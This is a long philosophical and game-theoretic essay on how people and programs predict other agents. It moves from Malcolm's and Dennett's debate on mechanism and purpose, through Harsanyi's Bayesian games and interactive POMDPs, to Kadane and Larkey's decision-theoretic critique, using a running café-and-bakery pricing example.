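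If so, a predictor whose forecast fails can't blame the principle. She must have misjudged what the other person wanted or believed, or missed an obstacle. The softmax rule is a stronger claim because it specifies how often people will take the worse option, so a long enough record could prove it wrong.

Malcolm then argues that if mechanism were true, nobody would have any goals. If the man's neural state was sufficient for his movements, he would have gone up the ladder in the same way without wanting his hat. But a desire causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it, so the desire didn't cause the climb. The same is true of every other desire and intention. Since it makes no sense to say that people have intentions that never affect what they do, Malcolm concludes that under mechanism people would have no intentions.

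Malcolm compares this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor opens the door. The man didn't open the door, because nothing he did had any effect on it. If a second motor was turning the knob, he didn't turn the knob either. If mechanism is true, the same applies to the movement of his hand. Malcolm adds that stating something is an intentional act, so nobody could state that mechanism was true without giving a counterexample to it. He accepts that this doesn't make mechanism false.

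The claim that the man would have climbed anyway is the weak point. His neural state may have been enough to produce the climb, but he might not have been in that state if he hadn't wanted his hat. Similarly, the voltages in the café's computer are enough to produce the price its profit-calculating program posts, but they would have been different if matching had earned less than holding.

Malcolm anticipates a reply of this kind from philosophers who identify intentions with brain states. He answers that it is meaningless to look for an intention somewhere in the brain. He also rejects the idea that one brain state causes both the intention and the movement, because it would then be conceivable that people always did the opposite of what they intended. These answers bear on whether intentions are causes, but a predictor does not need to settle that question. If people who want their hats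 back are reliably in the sort of neural state that leads to climbing, then what a man wants is good evidence of what he will do.

Malcolm's last example is a boy who drops a ball and runs after it. He supposes that a technician can predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the boy's nervous system alone, more accurately than an onlooker who assumes that the boy wants the ball. The technician can also control the boy's limbs by altering his neural states. Malcolm thinks that if such demonstrations became common, we would stop regarding other people's behaviour as influenced by desires.

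But the onlooker has a reason to change her method only if the technician is controlling the boy, rather than just predicting what he will do. Suppose someone kicks the ball to one side. If the technician is only predicting, the boy sees the ball change direction, his neural state changes and he turns. The technician predicts the turn from the boy's brain, and the onlooker predicts it from the boy's wish to get the ball. If the technician is controlling the boy and ignores the kick, the boy runs straight on and the onlooker's prediction is wrong.

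Malcolm ends by admitting that he isn't entirely convinced that a complete neural explanation rules out a complete explanation by purposes. He hopes that his paper will provoke a convincing defence of the view that the two explanations are compatible.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett attempts such a defence in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). He first distinguishes two roles a belief can play in an explanation. If a man's belief that a gun is loaded gives him a heart attack, the belief is only a cause, and he could be wrong about whether it caused the attack. If he throws himself to the floor because he believes the gun is loaded, the belief also shows why his action made sense. Explanations by purposes are of this second kind, and showing that an action made sense doesn't obviously require denying that it had physical causes.

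Dennett separates the intentional stance from any moral commitment, and he thinks Strawson conflates the two. A hunter may stalk a tiger by asking what he would do if someone were hunting him. He treats the tiger as rational, perhaps very successfully, and then shoots it. Seeing the tiger as a person to whom he owes something would be a further decision. Dennett holds that this decision requires the intentional stance, but that someone can take the stance without making the decision.

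Dennett then considers why the methods seem to conflict. Suppose someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Anyone can do the multiplication and answer yes. But suppose the questioner adds that his wife designed the machine and that she is no mathematician. The predictor can't assume that the calculator multiplies correctly, because that is now in question, so he studies her blueprints. He doesn't assume that it multiplies incorrectly either, and the blueprints may well show that it will print 108. Dennett thinks we associate mechanical explanations with irrationality because we mostly turn to them when something has broken down.

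The hardest objection Dennett discusses comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who in 1957 defined behaviour as rational if and only if some logically relevant consideration could influence it. MacIntyre reasoned that if giving a man a new argument is both necessary and sufficient to change his mind, then the state of his glands can't also be sufficient. Dennett takes the underlying worry to be that a system with fixed causes can't adapt as a rational agent must, and he illustrates it with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and on one occasion a wasp did this forty times in a row.

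Dennett agrees that every finite mechanism has some limit of this kind, however much a designer improves it. He infers only that human beings are imperfectly rational, which is unsurprising. Whether a response is rational doesn't depend on whether it had to happen, just as 108 can be the right answer even though the calculator had to print it. People can also respond to argument even though their behaviour has causes. An argument sets off sound waves that affect the listener's brain, so if someone had argued with the listener earlier, the causes of his behaviour would have been different.

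Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, thinks this reply misreads MacIntyre, whose definition may require only that at least one relevant consideration can influence the behaviour. An agent can meet that condition and still have limits like the wasp's. Strander finds a different mistake, in the word "determine". If a good roll of two dice is one that scores more than seven, the score determines whether a roll counts as good, but something else can still cause the dice to land as they did. In the same way, openness to argument may determine whether behaviour counts as rational while events in the brain determine that it occurs. This answer is simpler than Dennett's and doesn't depend on how flexible the mechanism is.

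Dennett cares about whether an input affects someone as information or bypasses his reasoning. He imagines a man named Tom who believes he has an older brother in Cleveland because a surgeon implanted the belief. In one version, when someone asks the brother's name, Tom realises he has no memories of a brother and drops the belief. In another, Tom insists both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother. A friend who assumes Tom is rational can predict his reaction in the first version but not in the second, although the belief was implanted in both.

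### Josephine and the vase

In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, Puttergill (1997) accepts that Dennett has reconciled mechanism with his own kind of explanation by beliefs and desires, but denies that people rely on this kind when they hold someone responsible. In his example, Josephine smashes a priceless Ming vase. We don't blame her if an epileptic seizure made her do it, because we regard the breakage as a movement of her body rather than something she did. We blame her if she broke it out of spite, wanting nobody else to own it since she never could.

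Puttergill takes the ordinary view to be that we blame Josephine in the second case because the breakage began with her. If a full account of her behaviour traces it back to events beyond her control, it is hard to see why the blame should rest with her. Dennett's stance requires only that we can make sense of what she does, and predict it, by treating her as rational. This doesn't show that she is the source of her actions in the sense blame seems to require.

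This may be a serious objection to Dennett's account of responsibility, but it doesn't affect his account of prediction. A museum guard who knows how Josephine feels about the vase has good reason to keep her away from it. The guard's forecast is just as good if her spite has a complete causal history going back to before she was born. This kind of forecast works only when her wishes affect what she does, so it would be useless for predicting her movements during a seizure.

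### Deliberating in someone else's place

There is a more direct route from prediction to freedom, which starts from the predictor's own reasoning:

1. Anyone who deliberates must take her options to be open.
2. To predict someone by their options is to deliberate in their place.
3. So the predictor must take the other person's options to be open.

Peter van Inwagen defends the first step in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which is which. The man can decide which handle to try first, but he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, because he believes he could leave by only one of them. Van Inwagen concludes that to deliberate between two actions, we must believe that we can do either. He also argues that if determinism is true, nobody can do anything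 other than what they do. Together these claims imply that a determinist contradicts himself whenever he deliberates.

Tomis Kapitan offers a weaker reading of the first step, on which a deliberator's options need only be open relative to what she knows. When the café's owner considers her price, nothing she knows rules out either matching or holding. That may be all the openness she needs, and it is compatible with determinism.

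The example of the two doors shows that this can't be quite enough, since nothing the man knows rules out his leaving by either one. Derk Pereboom adds a second condition, that the deliberator must believe that if she judged an option best, she would normally carry it out as a result. The man in the room doesn't believe this about both doors, but the café's owner believes it about both prices because she knows that whichever one she chooses will go on the board. Neither condition requires a deliberator to believe that the past has left her choice unsettled, so a determinist can meet both without contradiction.

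Dennett argues that options look open to the person choosing because no system can hold a complete and accurate description of itself, so nobody can have all the data needed to predict their own future. Another person might have the data, but telling the agent the forecast would change the situation it was based on. The café's options can therefore be open relative to what the owner knows but closed relative to what a very well-informed baker knows. The person deliberating needs the options to be open, but that doesn't automatically make them open to someone else predicting the result.

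The second step draws on simulation theory, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s to explain how people understand one another. On this theory, the baker imagines herself in the owner's position, with the owner's costs and customers, decides what she would do, and expects the owner to do the same. On the rival view, often called theory-theory, she applies generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to action, and need not use her own decision-making as a model.

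Prediction by options can work without simulation. A spreadsheet could produce the softmax forecast for the café without anyone deliberating in the owner's place. Simulation is more plausible for a question such as what the owner would do if the council closed the street for six months. Few people have a theory of café owners that covers this, but most could imagine running the café and think of a response. The second step is therefore true of one common way of predicting by options but not of the method in general.

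Even if the baker simulates the owner, she need not share the beliefs she uses in the simulation. She can reason as though her discount might continue, because the owner thinks it might, without doubting her own plan to end it on Friday. If the owner also believes she can choose either price, the baker can use that belief without sharing it. The day after the café matches, the baker can still put herself in the owner's place to work out why, even though she knows the café did not hold its price.

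So the conclusion doesn't follow, but one part of the argument survives in a different form. Pereboom's second condition concerns what a deliberator must believe about her own choice. The predictor needs something similar to be true of the other person, namely that she would normally take whichever option she judged best. This fails for the man with two doors. An onlooker who knows that the left door is locked should expect him to leave by the right one, whichever he chooses first. It also failed for the café when its software went on matching after wages rose. In both cases the predictor's mistake would be to think that the choice controlled the outcome.

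Prediction would be harder if an agent's options were open in the strongest sense, so that nothing about the agent settled which one it took. *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, by Theriault and Young, retells a story about the chess champion Garry Kasparov that illustrates this. In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue, the machine made a strange, self-destructive rook move that Kasparov couldn't explain from what he knew of how it worked. Possible explanations were that the computer was hiding its abilities or that it had seen more than twenty moves ahead. After the next game, he accused IBM of letting a grandmaster play for it. In fact, a bug had made the computer pick the move at random. Kasparov could not have predicted the move by thinking about the computer's goals, and doing so afterwards only misled him about what it could do.

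### What people attribute to a robot they are trying to predict

Whether or not the logic requires it, people might start treating something as free once they think about its goals. An experiment by Waytz and colleagues (2010), which Theriault and Young describe, comes close to testing this. Participants watched videos of robots that didn't look human. Each video stopped partway through an action. In one, a robot had just cleared the dishes from a table, and participants read that it would put them either in the drawers or on the counter. One group predicted which ending would happen and earned a bonus for correct answers. The control group only read the endings. Both groups then saw the rest of the video.

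Afterwards, participants rated how much each robot had a mind of its own, consciousness, intentions, desires and emotions. The group that had made predictions gave significantly higher ratings. Theriault and Young don't give the size of the difference, and they don't list free will among the ratings. "A mind of its own" is perhaps the closest to free will, but a participant could give a high rating for that just because the robot was hard to predict.

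The study also can't show which method the participants used. Someone could have guessed that the dishes would go in the drawers by asking what the robot was trying to do, or by remembering how robots in earlier videos had behaved. Only one of the two groups could earn money, so the higher ratings may partly reflect closer attention. A robot's emotions also do little to help predict where it will put the plates. If predicting leads people to attribute emotions they don't need for the prediction, it could also lead them to attribute free will they don't need for it.

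People also attribute goals when nobody has asked them for a prediction. Theriault and Young describe a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple geometric shapes move around. Viewers called a large triangle a bully and said that a small one rescued a circle. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain described the film mostly in terms of movement, which shows that describing the shapes as agents is optional. To test the link with freedom directly, researchers could ask some participants to predict a robot's behavior from its goals and others to predict it from its program, then ask both groups whether the robot could have done something else.

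## The view from game theory that a rival is rational and autonomous

Unlike the robot with the dishes, a rival often tries to predict the person who is predicting it. While the baker works out what the café will charge, the café's owner may be working out what the bakery will charge. Game theory studies situations like this. In his Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, the economist John Harsanyi describes it as a theory of rational behaviour for people who must each choose according to how they expect the others to respond.

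### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose the two shops set their coffee prices each morning before either can see the other's. Now that wages have risen, the café earns £40 a day if it discounts. If it charges full price, it earns £30 when the bakery discounts and £60 when the bakery doesn't. The bakery's takings follow the same pattern. The table gives the café's takings first and the bakery's second.

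| | Bakery discounts | Bakery charges full price |
|---|---|---|
| Café discounts | £40, £40 | £40, £30 |
| Café charges full price | £30, £40 | £60, £60 |

A player's best response is the option that does best against what the others do. The café's best response is to match the other shop, whether that shop discounts or charges full price. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. This game has two equilibria without randomness, one in which both shops discount and one in which neither does. In a third, each shop discounts with probability 2/3, so the other expects £40 whether or not it discounts.

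The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that a concept like equilibrium can be used either to advise players or to predict what they will do. As a prediction, it doesn't help the baker much here. The prediction is that the café will do the same as she does, unless they are both randomising, but she wanted the forecast to help her decide what to do.

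In other games, the equilibrium is unique but predicts a player's choice no better than a coin toss. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose, so in equilibrium each player shows heads half the time. Game theorists disagree about whether players really randomise or whether the probabilities only describe the opponent's uncertainty. Either way, a rational rival can be harder to predict than a careless one who favours heads.

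### Harsanyi's types

The table assumes that each shop knows what the other earns. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers games in which players lack such knowledge, such as a price war between two firms that are unsure of each other's costs and finances. The baker's best price then depends on what she thinks the café earns, what she thinks its owner believes about the bakery's earnings, what she thinks the owner believes about her own beliefs, and so on without end.

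Harsanyi solves this by imagining that chance sets each firm's costs, finances and information before the game starts. Both firms know the probability of every combination, but each sees only its own result, which is called its type. A firm's type covers everything relevant that it knows and the other may not, including how much it knows about the other. The endless series of beliefs about beliefs is then no longer a problem, because a firm can calculate any of them from the shared probabilities.

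Suppose that the café may have found a cheaper supplier, in which case discounting earns it £70 a day whatever the bakery does. The baker and the café's owner both know that three cafés in four have such a supplier, but only the owner knows whether hers does. A café with the cheap supplier will discount, because full price never earns it more than £60. The baker therefore puts the probability of a discount at 0.75 or higher. Charging full price would earn her at most 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 60, or £37.50, so she discounts and earns £40. An owner who still has the usual supplier can work out that the baker will discount, so she discounts too, earning £40 instead of £30. If the baker had known that this café had no cheap supplier, both shops could have charged full price and earned £60.

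Forecasting the café's price therefore requires knowing the café's costs and goals, and also what the baker believes about them.

The shared probabilities are the least realistic part of the model. The café was not drawn at random from a population of cafés, and two strangers may start with different ideas of what the other is like. Albrecht and Stone consider the assumption impractical for someone designing a program that will meet unknown agents. Harsanyi extends the theory to players who don't start from shared probabilities.

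A player may not know which options a rival has, as when an army doesn't know how many guns the enemy can fire. Harsanyi shows that the theory can treat an unavailable option as an available one with a terrible payoff. If the café's lease forbids discounts, the baker can cross "discount" off the café's list of options, or she can keep it there and assume it would lose the café £10,000 a day. Either way, she predicts that the café will charge full price. The list therefore doesn't have to match what the café can really do, as long as the payoffs keep a rational owner from choosing the impossible options.

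This equivalence depends on the rationality assumption. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.05, a forbidden discount has a forecast probability of 0.05 if it is still on the list and zero if it isn't.

### What common knowledge of rationality adds

Harsanyi assumes that every player maximises expected payoff. The example of the cheap supplier also requires players to know about each other's rationality. The café with the cheap supplier discounts simply because its owner is rational. The baker discounts because she is rational and knows that the owner is too. The café with the usual supplier discounts only if its owner knows that the baker is rational and that the baker knows the owner is.

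Common knowledge supplies all of these layers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. If each student has heard about the delay privately, they all know, but each may think that nobody else does. Once a student announces it aloud, everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Rationality is common knowledge when the players know in this same way that they are all rational.

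How much this adds to a forecast depends on the game. It leads to a single prediction in the game with the cheap supplier, but rules out nothing in the original game between the two shops. A rational owner may discount because she expects the baker to, and the baker may discount because she expects the owner to. The same reasoning supports full price equally well.

According to the encyclopedia article *Common knowledge (logic)*, theorists long regarded common knowledge of rationality as fundamental, until Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that equilibrium in two-player games doesn't require it. Suppose that the baker and the café owner each know the other's payoffs, rationality and forecast. The baker then expects the café to do only what is best against the owner's forecast, and the owner expects the same of the bakery. Each forecast therefore contains only best responses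 to the other, which makes the pair an equilibrium. This assumes a lot about what the players know of each other's beliefs, but it doesn't require them to be agents in any further sense.

Players in Harsanyi's kind of game never consider that a rival might be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a convention among the theorists who use his model, not a feature of the mathematics. Even a small doubt about a rival's rationality can change a player's best choice. Suppose the baker thinks a café with the cheap supplier would still charge full price 15 percent of the time, out of habit or by mistake. The probability of a discount from such a café falls from 0.75 to about 0.64. If she also expects a café with the usual supplier to charge full price, she now does slightly better by charging full price herself (£40.88) than by discounting (£40), so the argument that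 led every café to discount no longer works.

### Putting the other agent into the state of the world

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to equilibrium because there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and because an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do when the others depart from it. Their planning programs first predict what the other agent will do, using all the available information, and then choose the best response. This procedure comes from Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, who argued with Harsanyi about whether a player needs equilibrium at all.

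They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard tool for planning under uncertainty. It describes an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the best expected reward over time. An ordinary POMDP can represent a second agent only as noise. A baker who planned this way would assume a fixed chance that the café next door changes its price, and would never revise that chance based on experience with the café.

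In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, the interactive POMDP, each state pairs a physical state of the world with a model of the other agent. The baker might give a probability of 0.3 to "a street market tomorrow, and a café that wants profit and expects me to discount", and divide the remaining 0.7 among other pairs. As she learns more, she can revise her view of the café in the same way as her view of the market.

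Every model has three parts: what the other agent has observed so far, a function that turns these observations into a probability for each of its actions, and a description of how the world supplies it with observations. Models differ in where the function comes from. In an intentional model, it follows from the agent's beliefs and preferences, on the assumption that the agent chooses rationally. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that this is what Dennett calls the intentional stance. An intentional model is also equivalent to one of Harsanyi's types. In a subintentional model, the function is specified directly. The crudest subintentional model gives every action the same probability. Another kind, the finite-state controller, moves between a fixed number of internal states as observations arrive and has a set action for each state.

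A model can combine an agent's beliefs and goals with some facts about its machinery. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention that an agent's behavior may also depend on its processor speed and memory, and that a more complete type could include them. Such a model would predict better but take more work to solve.

### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate their method with a game from earlier work by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra. A player faces two doors, one with a prize behind it and the other with a tiger. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The player can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time.

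Take a player who looks only one step ahead, and let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected value of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

Listening has a value of −1, so opening is better only when p is above 0.9. p starts at 0.5, so the player listens. One growl from the left raises p to 0.85, which isn't enough. After a second growl from the left, p is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the player opens the right-hand door.

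If the penalty for finding the tiger is only 20, the value of opening becomes 30p − 20, and the threshold drops to 19/30, or about 0.63. A single growl is then enough to justify opening. The table compares the two penalties.

| Growls from the left | Probability of tiger on the left | Value of opening right (tiger costs 100) | Value of opening right (tiger costs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | −5 |
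| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Suppose someone who has watched the game at a penalty of 100 models the player as a finite-state controller that listens until one side is two growls ahead, then opens the other door. At this penalty, the controller gives the same forecasts as the intentional model, even when growls conflict. When the penalty falls to 20 and the player knows it, the intentional model predicts that the player will open a door after one growl, but the controller still predicts a second round of listening.

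For this player, waiting for a lead of two growls is the best rule at any penalty from about 63 to about 354, so the controller remains useful when the penalty changes within that range. The observer can ignore the player's goals unless the penalty moves outside it, in which case the observer needs either the goals or a new set of observations.

The intentional model's advantage also depends on getting the rest of the player's type right. Suppose that opening the tiger's door has a payoff of -20, the player has heard one growl and there are two moves left. Opening a door now is worth 5.5, but the game then puts the tiger behind a random door. The best second move is then to listen, which brings the total to 4.5. Listening first and opening only if the next growl agrees is worth about 5.5. A player who plans both moves will therefore listen again, as the controller predicts. In this case,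 an observer who knows the player's payoffs but is wrong about how far ahead the player looks will predict less accurately than one who uses the controller and ignores payoffs.

### Revising a model of the other agent

In the two-player version, Ann and Bob each choose whether to open one of the doors or listen. If either opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door before the next round. Each player also hears creaks, which indicate with 90 percent accuracy whether the other has opened a door and which one. Bob's choices don't affect Ann's payoff directly, but she needs to predict them because once he opens a door, the growls she heard earlier no longer indicate where the tiger is.

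Suppose Ann has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Bob doesn't either. She listens, then revises her beliefs in two stages. In the first, she predicts what Bob will do by solving his decision problem, and finds that someone with his beliefs would listen. She then works out what he would hear and conclude. If the tiger is on the left, he has a 0.85 chance of hearing it there, so she gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.425, to "the tiger is on the left and Bob thinks it probably is". She gives 0.075 to "the tiger is on the right but Bob thinks it is probably on the left", and works out the two remaining cases the same way.

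In the second stage, she updates these figures with what she has heard. A growl from the left and no creak make her 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left. If it is, Bob probably heard a growl from the left too, and so also thinks the tiger is more likely to be there. She can now put the probability that he believes this at 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75, without having seen him do anything.

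If Ann's model of Bob is subintentional, she takes the probability of each of his actions directly from the model. She also adds what he probably heard to his record of observations, instead of working out how it would change his beliefs.

An intentional model divides the probability equally among the actions that are best for Bob, given his beliefs, and gives every other action zero. Under the softmax rule, he would occasionally choose a worse action. If he looks one step ahead and his probability for the left is exactly 0.9, listening and opening the right-hand door are equally good and get one half each. At 0.89 he is certain to listen.

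A single mistake can therefore eliminate a correct model of what someone wants. If the baker considers only models in which the café is sure to match her price, and the café then keeps its price unchanged, every model has a probability of zero and the calculation fails. Adding a model in which every action is equally likely prevents this, because no action can rule it out. But the baker would then treat one mistake by the café's owner as proof that the café acts at random.

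Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the interactive version with an ordinary POMDP that treats Bob as noise. If Ann has no information about Bob's beliefs, and he looks one step ahead, she expects him to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. The noise model uses the same probabilities throughout the game. With the interactive model, in a game of three moves, Ann uses what she learns from her first move to revise her forecast for the second to 0.966 for listening, about 0.009 for the left-hand door and 0.025 for the right. Her expected reward in games of two moves is higher with the interactive model because it accounts for how many moves Bob has left, and the gap is wider in games of three. These calculations assume that Bob is rational and that Ann knows his payoffs, so they don't show how she would do against a person.

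### Models within models

In this example, Ann models Bob as someone who doesn't think about her. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define levels of such reasoning. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about level-0 agents and subintentional models, an agent at level 2 has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. Each agent therefore assumes that it reasons more deeply than its rival, and it may fail to predict a rival that reasons more deeply than it does. It can't solve this by modelling the rival completely, because the rival's reasoning may include a model of the agent itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

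The levels give each agent one forecast where equilibrium left two, but the forecast depends on what we assume about level 0. Suppose a level-0 café treats the bakery as equally likely to discount or not. Charging full price is worth £45 to the café and discounting £40, so it charges full price. A level-1 baker who predicts this also charges full price, as does a level-2 owner who predicts the baker. If the level-0 café had instead put the chance of a discount at 0.8, full price would have been worth only £36 and every level would have discounted. The assumed probability, which doesn't describe anyone's goals, therefore decides between the two equilibria. When a rival is also predicting, prediction by options has to start from a guess like this or from something like Harsanyi's shared probabilities.

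Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. If an agent considers M models at each level, then with l levels it has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand. Even one POMDP is hard to solve when the number of moves is limited, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP when the number is unlimited. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the work by tracking a random sample of models, copying those that fit the observations and dropping those that don't. This makes larger problems manageable, including one about drone reconnaissance, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

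### Autonomy as a separate assumption

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's autonomy assumption has two postulates, that no agent directly changes another's model (model non-manipulability) and that no agent directly observes it (model non-observability). Mathematically, they restrict what actions can change and what observations can depend on. The baker's actions change only the physical world, and her observations depend only on the physical world and on what she and the café do.

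The baker can still influence the owner through things the owner notices, such as a price cut. She can also interfere with what the owner can see, because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow the physical world to include anything that affects another agent's senses. Modeling a developer who can inspect and retrain an AI system would require dropping both postulates.

Neither postulate mentions beliefs, goals or rationality. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use both to derive the rule for revising beliefs, first for intentional models, which treat the agent as rational, and again for subintentional models, which can be just functions from observations to actions. A finite-state controller in a locked box therefore counts as autonomous, although it has no goals. The café's profit-calculating program would lose its autonomy if its code and password leaked, but it would still choose the more profitable price.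 Neither rationality nor autonomy implies the other, so game theory makes two separate assumptions about a rival, one about how it chooses and one about what access other agents have to it.

The derivation also seems to need an assumption that the postulates don't provide. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi apply non-manipulability by requiring that only the agent's beliefs change from one step to the next in an intentional model, and only the observation record in a subintentional one. But the baker's inability to change the café's goals or software doesn't mean nobody else can. The owner may decide to retire, or a new manager may replace the pricing rule. To allow for this, the baker has to include the possibility in her model from the start, for example by treating the software and the people who review it as a single agent.

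## The view that a rival is one more uncertain event

The baker may need much less than a full model of the café's owner to set her own price. If the café discounts with probability p, charging full price earns the bakery an average of 30p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 30p pounds. Discounting earns it £40 whatever the café does, so full price is better on average whenever p is below 2/3. The owner's goals, beliefs and rationality matter to this decision only through their effect on p.

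In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should assign probabilities to what the others might do, as she would to tomorrow's weather, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. She can get the probabilities from past prices, from psychology or from thinking about the other player's options. So she may predict the other player from his options, but she can decide rationally without doing so.

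### What the decision needs

The paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted, opens with a passage from the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They choose to treat probability as long-run frequency. This makes it hard to give a probability that one particular café will discount next Monday, because there is no long run of such Mondays. The baker can still have a subjective probability for it, or for any other event, because a subjective probability is a degree of belief.

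Kadane and Larkey conclude that, on this view, it matters little how many players a game has or whether one player's gain is another's loss. The baker's sum shows why, since it contains only her own takings. If there were ten cafés in the street, she would need a probability for each combination of prices, but she would use these probabilities in the same way.

People who hold this view put more weight than conventional theory does on whether a game is played once or repeatedly. In a single round, the baker can average over her opinions about what the café owner expects. Suppose she thinks the owner is as likely as not to expect a discount from the bakery, and that the café will discount with probability 0.9 if so and 0.2 if not. Then p, her probability that the café will discount, is 0.55, and she no longer needs the opinions that produced it. If the shops set prices every morning, however,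 her price today may affect what the café does tomorrow, and what the café does today is evidence of how it will behave later.

Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, defends a similar position. He places other people in the outer world of a decision problem, and says that in daily life we often treat them as reliable automata, much like traffic. For Spohn, game theory begins when we take them seriously as persons and predict their actions from their aims and beliefs, assuming they act rationally. He therefore regards game theory as the special case of decision theory in which decision makers apply the theory to one another.

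### What Harsanyi thought this left out

Harsanyi replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, he objects that rejecting game theory's solutions means "throwing away an important piece of information", which is that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

The baker can lose money by ignoring what she knows about the café's profits. Suppose the café discounted on two of the last eight mornings and has just found a supplier that makes discounting worth £70 a day, whatever the bakery does. Full price never earns the café more than £60. If the baker relies on the record, she puts the probability of a discount, p, at 0.25, charges full price and expects £52.50. She gets £30, because a rational owner with this supplier will certainly discount. If she had considered the owner's profits, she would have discounted too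 and earned £40.

Kadane and Larkey can still take the supplier into account. In *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their view as that, for a player, it is an empirical question whether the others are rational, or think that she is. If the baker has good evidence that the owner is rational and knows about the £70, she should put p close to 1. But Kadane and Larkey deny that her own rationality obliges her to believe the owner is rational.

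Kadane and Larkey published a one-page reply, and Harsanyi's rejoinder ended the direct exchange. A year later, Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, which argues that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do decide, and that poor testing of models allows the confusion to persist. The claim that the owner ought to discount, given her profits, is about how she should decide, so a forecast that she will discount needs evidence about her.

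Game-playing programs give some support to this distinction. Early chess programs were designed to play against an opponent who never made a mistake. Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers came to recognise that real players have limitations, and that a program that took these into account could do better than one that assumed perfect play. Harsanyi could accept this, because he also says that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations about opponents who are less than fully rational. He would form those expectations by starting from a perfectly rational player and adjusting for the opponent's limitations.

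Harsanyi and his critics disagree more deeply about cases in which rationality does not determine the forecast, as in the original game between the two shops. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, Harsanyi thought game theory should investigate how to choose the probabilities themselves "in a rational manner". He and the economist Reinhard Selten later developed such a theory, which selects one equilibrium in every game. In the café's case, it would select full price, which is better for both shops.

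One argument for expecting an equilibrium assumes that everyone must be able to know the theory of rational play. If the theory recommends a price to each shop, each can work out what it recommends to the other. The recommended prices must therefore be ones where no shop can do better by charging a different price, given the other's. Spohn points out that this shows only that a theory must pick an equilibrium if it picks exactly one choice for each player. The argument doesn't show that rationality picks out exactly one choice.

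Larrouy and Lecouteux find a related gap in later work that builds the players' rationality into their probabilities. They argue that theorists in this work start with an equilibrium and then construct the beliefs that would make it rational to play. This can describe a choice already made, but it doesn't help a baker who hasn't yet chosen. Like Kadane and Larkey, they want a psychological account of where the probabilities come from. They also accept Harsanyi's demand that the account cover players who believe each other to be rational.

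They ask whether a player can treat a rational rival's decision as a chance event when the rival faces the same problem. They answer that each player simulates the other's reasoning. The baker's probabilities may therefore depend on her own choice, even if the shops set their prices at the same moment. If she predicts the café owner's decision by imagining how someone like herself would reason, then leaning towards full price may make her expect full price from the café. Weather forecasts don't depend on the forecaster's choices in this way, since deciding to leave her umbrella at home gives her no reason to expect less rain.

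### Getting the probability from a record

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is a simple way to get p without any of this. In the version Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe, the predictor assumes that the other agent chooses its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and she starts with a prior over possible distributions.

Suppose the café either matches or ignores each of the bakery's price cuts, and let θ be the unknown probability that it matches. Under a uniform prior, the baker considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She then sees seven matches in eight rounds. A café with a given θ would produce this record with a probability proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ), so she weights each value of θ by that amount. The average of θ under these weights is her forecast for the next round. With m matches in n rounds, the average is

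P(match) = (m + 1) / (n + 2)

Here that gives 8/10, or 0.8, compared with a raw frequency of 0.875. The prior has the effect of adding two imaginary rounds to the record, one match and one hold.

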